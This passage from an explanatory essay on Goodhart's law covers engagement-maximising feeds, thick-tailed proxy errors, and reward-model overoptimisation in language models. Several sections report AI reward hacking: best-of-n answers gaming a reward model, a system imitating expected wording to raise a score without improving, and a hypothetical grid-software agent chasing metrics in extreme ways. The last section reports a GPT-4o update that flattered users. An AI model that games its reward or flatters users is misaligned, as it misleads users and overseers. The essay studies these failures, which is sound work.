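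The model also assumes that the designer suffers when the system ignores something, and so has a reason to fix it, but the traffic on Hall Lane does not harm Google.

### Users who want to stop but keep watching

The theorem assumes that each person's wishes are consistent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption to study feeds that people watch for longer than they would like. They compare such a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A host who sees the empty bowl may refill it, while the guest who emptied it hopes someone will take it away.

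In their model each user has two selves. The considered self weighs the value of watching against other uses of the time and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The model has four quantities:

- *v*, the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested;
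- *W*, the value of spending the same time on something else;
- *q*, the chance after each item that the considered self still wants more;
- *p*, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The considered self enjoys an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, gaining *v* − *W* from each. It then wants to leave, but the impulsive self keeps watching for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes *W*. The expected net value of a session is therefore

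(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*),

and its expected length is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the net value would be negative, the user never opens the app.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5 to an interested user, other activities are worth 1, and his interest lasts for 10 items on average. The next table compares some changes that a platform might make to his feed:

| Feed | Items watched | Net value to the user |
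|---|---|---|
| No impulsive viewing (*p* = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Better content that interests him for 14 items (*p* = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| The original content made more moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as he will tolerate (*p* = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still (*p* = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured session length could not distinguish the second feed from the third, although one is worth seven times as much to the user as the other. If the platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit. Pushing *p* any further makes him quit abruptly, which a company that had seen only rising engagement would not expect.

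The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it infers what they want from what they do. Removing the profit motive would therefore not fix the problem by itself. When the more moreish items are also more valuable to users, a moderate amount of moreishness raises both viewing and welfare, and only the excess does harm.

The model probably understates the harm in one respect. It assumes that users correctly predict how long they will get stuck and that they stay away if the visit isn't worth it. People who underestimate this time would keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habit, which Allcott and colleagues found in their experiment on phone use, and any effect on other people.

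### Why rare, large errors matter

A proxy that tracks the goal well on average can still be a poor guide to the best option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They write the measure as

measure = goal + error

and ask what happens to the goal when a system keeps only the options with the highest measure, and then becomes ever more selective.

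The answer depends on the *tail* of each distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a thin tail because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while online video views have a thick tail because a few videos get thousands of times the average. An option with an enormous score is either extremely good or extremely overrated. If huge errors are more common than huge merit, most of the top-scoring options will be overrated.

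| Goal and error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|
| Both follow bell curves | The goal keeps improving, though the measure becomes less informative |
| Limited goal, error with a moderate (exponential) tail | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Limited goal, error with a thick (power-law) tail | The goal improves, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Error with the thickest tail among the worst options | The goal can fall without limit |

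El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a *weak* Goodhart's law when further optimisation is useless and a *strong* one when it does harm. For thick-tailed errors, they derive a rough limit on how selective a system should be. If the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ*, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1).

Most social scientists would consider a correlation of 0.9 high, but it is only enough to narrow the options to the top 49%. A correlation of 0.99 is enough for the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% requires 0.99995. By a similar rough rule, a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to pick one option in 50 billion if the errors followed a bell curve. A video recommender that chooses a few items from millions therefore relies heavily on its errors being thin-tailed.

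Facebook's post scores in 2019 had a thick tail, with a few posts scoring millions of times the average. Nobody measured how much those posts were worth to people, but they can hardly have been worth that much more than the average post. Most of the difference was presumably error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations change what a user asks for. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The algorithm that scored best on that measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the most satisfying algorithm gave 56,539. The researchers warn that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show how a test on fixed data can miss a feedback loop.

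Most of these results assume that errors are unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting on the measure keeps raising the goal, so the result is still benign. In another example, large errors have a thick tail and occur mostly when the goal is low. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal down to zero, and the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, contrary to what one might expect. How errors relate to the goal can therefore matter as much as how large they get. This is a concern for engagement ranking, where an insulting post may score highly because it is insulting.

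Similar results hold for language models. Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reward model's errors are thin-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. If the errors are thick-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested appeared to have thin-tailed errors, but they expect future ones might not, since thick tails are common in the world.

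### Stopping before the peak has passed

If stronger optimisation first helps the goal and then hurts it, a system could stop at the best point. The simplest setting for studying this is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the typical pattern on school mathematics problems, where results improved as *n* grew, then got worse.

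Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that for best-of-*n* and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point. It can only rise, only fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. A single peak is easy to find, and their method, HedgeTune, finds it from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The true scores are difficult to get. A video platform can approximate them by surveying viewers, but a navigation company would have to measure what happens on the streets it sends cars down.

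Stopping early also has a downside when true reward would not have fallen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks, on proxies of varying accuracy. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest it had no such peak, so always stopping early would often have given up gains for nothing. The 19.3% depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in deployed systems.

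They attribute the drop to sudden changes in the agent's behaviour. As optimisation gets stronger, the agent can jump from one extreme solution to another, much as a route search switches all its traffic from the main road to the lane once the lane is a second faster. They also derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop if someone can say in advance how far the proxy might be from the true reward.

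*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes an alternative that keeps the large number of answers. It adapts pessimism, the principle of marking down options whose value is uncertain, so that an answer gets an unusually high score only if the scoring program can evaluate it reliably.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more sceptical. It argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on how far developers optimise it. But without knowing where that point is, developers can't be sure the limit comes before it. For reversible harms, such as extra traffic on a lane, a company can go slightly too far, notice and turn back. The argument for a cautious limit is much stronger where the harm is permanent.

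In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent could do little harm because it would struggle to get any change accepted, but a highly competent one could find extreme ways to improve its measured results. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, but the designers have to find that amount.

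### Five corrections compared

| Correction | Example | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price or weight | A toll, or a penalty on local streets | An exchange rate between the omitted cost and the objective | A large enough gain outweighs it |
| A hard limit | A minimum delivery time | A threshold, and data showing when a choice would cross it | It allows all harm short of the threshold and blocks even very valuable exceptions |
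| A different target | Predicting illness in place of spending | A better measure, recorded for enough people | The new measure has gaps of its own |
| A change in the environment | A bollard or a turn ban | Knowledge of where the harm occurs, and authority to act there | It restricts everybody and can move the harm elsewhere |
| Weaker optimisation | Stopping early | An idea of where the true benefit peaks | It gives up real gains and may still stop too late |

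The town's budget shows why it is hard to set the right weight. Suppose the council rewards the manager for *a* + 0.9*b*, so that a pound spent on crossings counts for slightly less than a pound on roads. He still spends everything on roads. If the council raises the weight to 1.1, he spends everything on crossings. Welfare is 1.00 either way. No fixed weight makes an even split the single best choice, because each pound's value to the town depends on how much it has already spent.

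If the council instead rewards the manager for √*a* + *w*√*b*, it can get the weight badly wrong and still do well. With *w* at 0.5, half its correct value, the manager spends 0.8 on roads and 0.2 on crossings, and welfare is 1.34. Similarly, a penalty on a small street works better if it rises with the number of cars. A price also covers only the costs that somebody has included in it. The toll in Braess's example covered only delay, so it was zero on the free link however many people lived beside it.

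A hard limit can protect omitted goods without anyone deciding how much they are worth relative to other goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves every omitted good exactly as it was, and its objective matches people's preferences among the rest, any gain in the objective is a real gain. In the town, the manager can't touch the 0.3 spent on crossings, so he stops at 1.38, which is close to the best possible result. The council had to know that crossings mattered, but didn't have to decide how much a crossing is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it very difficult to protect a large and unknown set of goods, but a list is possible where the costs are already known, and the French scheme for marking secondary roads would have produced one.

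How well a limit works depends on where its threshold is set. Shanghai's 30-minute minimum for short food deliveries was too low to prevent the deadline cuts that couriers had complained about. Similarly, the manager would have taken most of the money for crossings if the council had protected only 0.1 of it.

Changing the target works best when a better measure already exists, as it did in the health-care program. Otherwise, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing it repeatedly. Once roads have 0.7 and crossings 0.3, another pound would do more good on crossings, so the council tells the manager to maximise *b*. The council can approach the even split, and a welfare of 1.41, by switching whenever another pound would do more good on the other item. This works only if the manager wastes nothing and shifts only a little money between the council's checks. YouTube's changes from clicks to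 watch time to surveys followed a similar pattern, but with years between corrections.

A new target also needs testing, and an average can hide problems in particular groups of users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 30 A/B tests using data from a short-video platform and checked whether early engagement led to the same launch decision as long-term viewing and retention. It did in 96.7% of the tests. But in 68% of the comparisons for separate groups of users, early engagement moved in the opposite direction from the overall long-term result. In simulated tests on advertising data, the figure was 13%. The study did not compare early engagement with each group's own long-term result, so these percentages do not measure how often the proxy was wrong about a group. The long-term outcome was also a form of engagement, so a proxy could pass this check and still favour a feed that people regret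 watching.

Changing the environment is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, as long as the company's data reflects the change. It also works no matter how much time a shortcut would save.

Weaker optimisation needs the least knowledge of what the objective leaves out, so it is attractive when the omitted costs are unknown. It is a crude remedy for known costs because it makes no use of what we know about them. For example, an app that chose at random among routes within two minutes of the fastest would send fewer cars down Hall Lane when the lane was slightly quicker, but it would also send some there when the main road was slightly quicker.

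### When people game the correction

Each measure added to an objective becomes a target too. If the council rewards the manager for the number of crossings, he can paint cheap ones on streets where nobody walks. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

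*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a recent case in which nobody set out to cheat. Developers had added a score for how well a system's stated reasons matched the expected ones. An automatic change to the system's instructions raised that score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

Using several measures at once can help, because an option has to do well on all of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures so that their errors partly cancel out. This works only if the errors are different. Clicks, comments and watch time can all rise when a post makes people angry, so adding them together does little to correct for anger.

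OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. People often give good ratings to answers that agree with them, and the company concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model had scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company withdrew the update within days.
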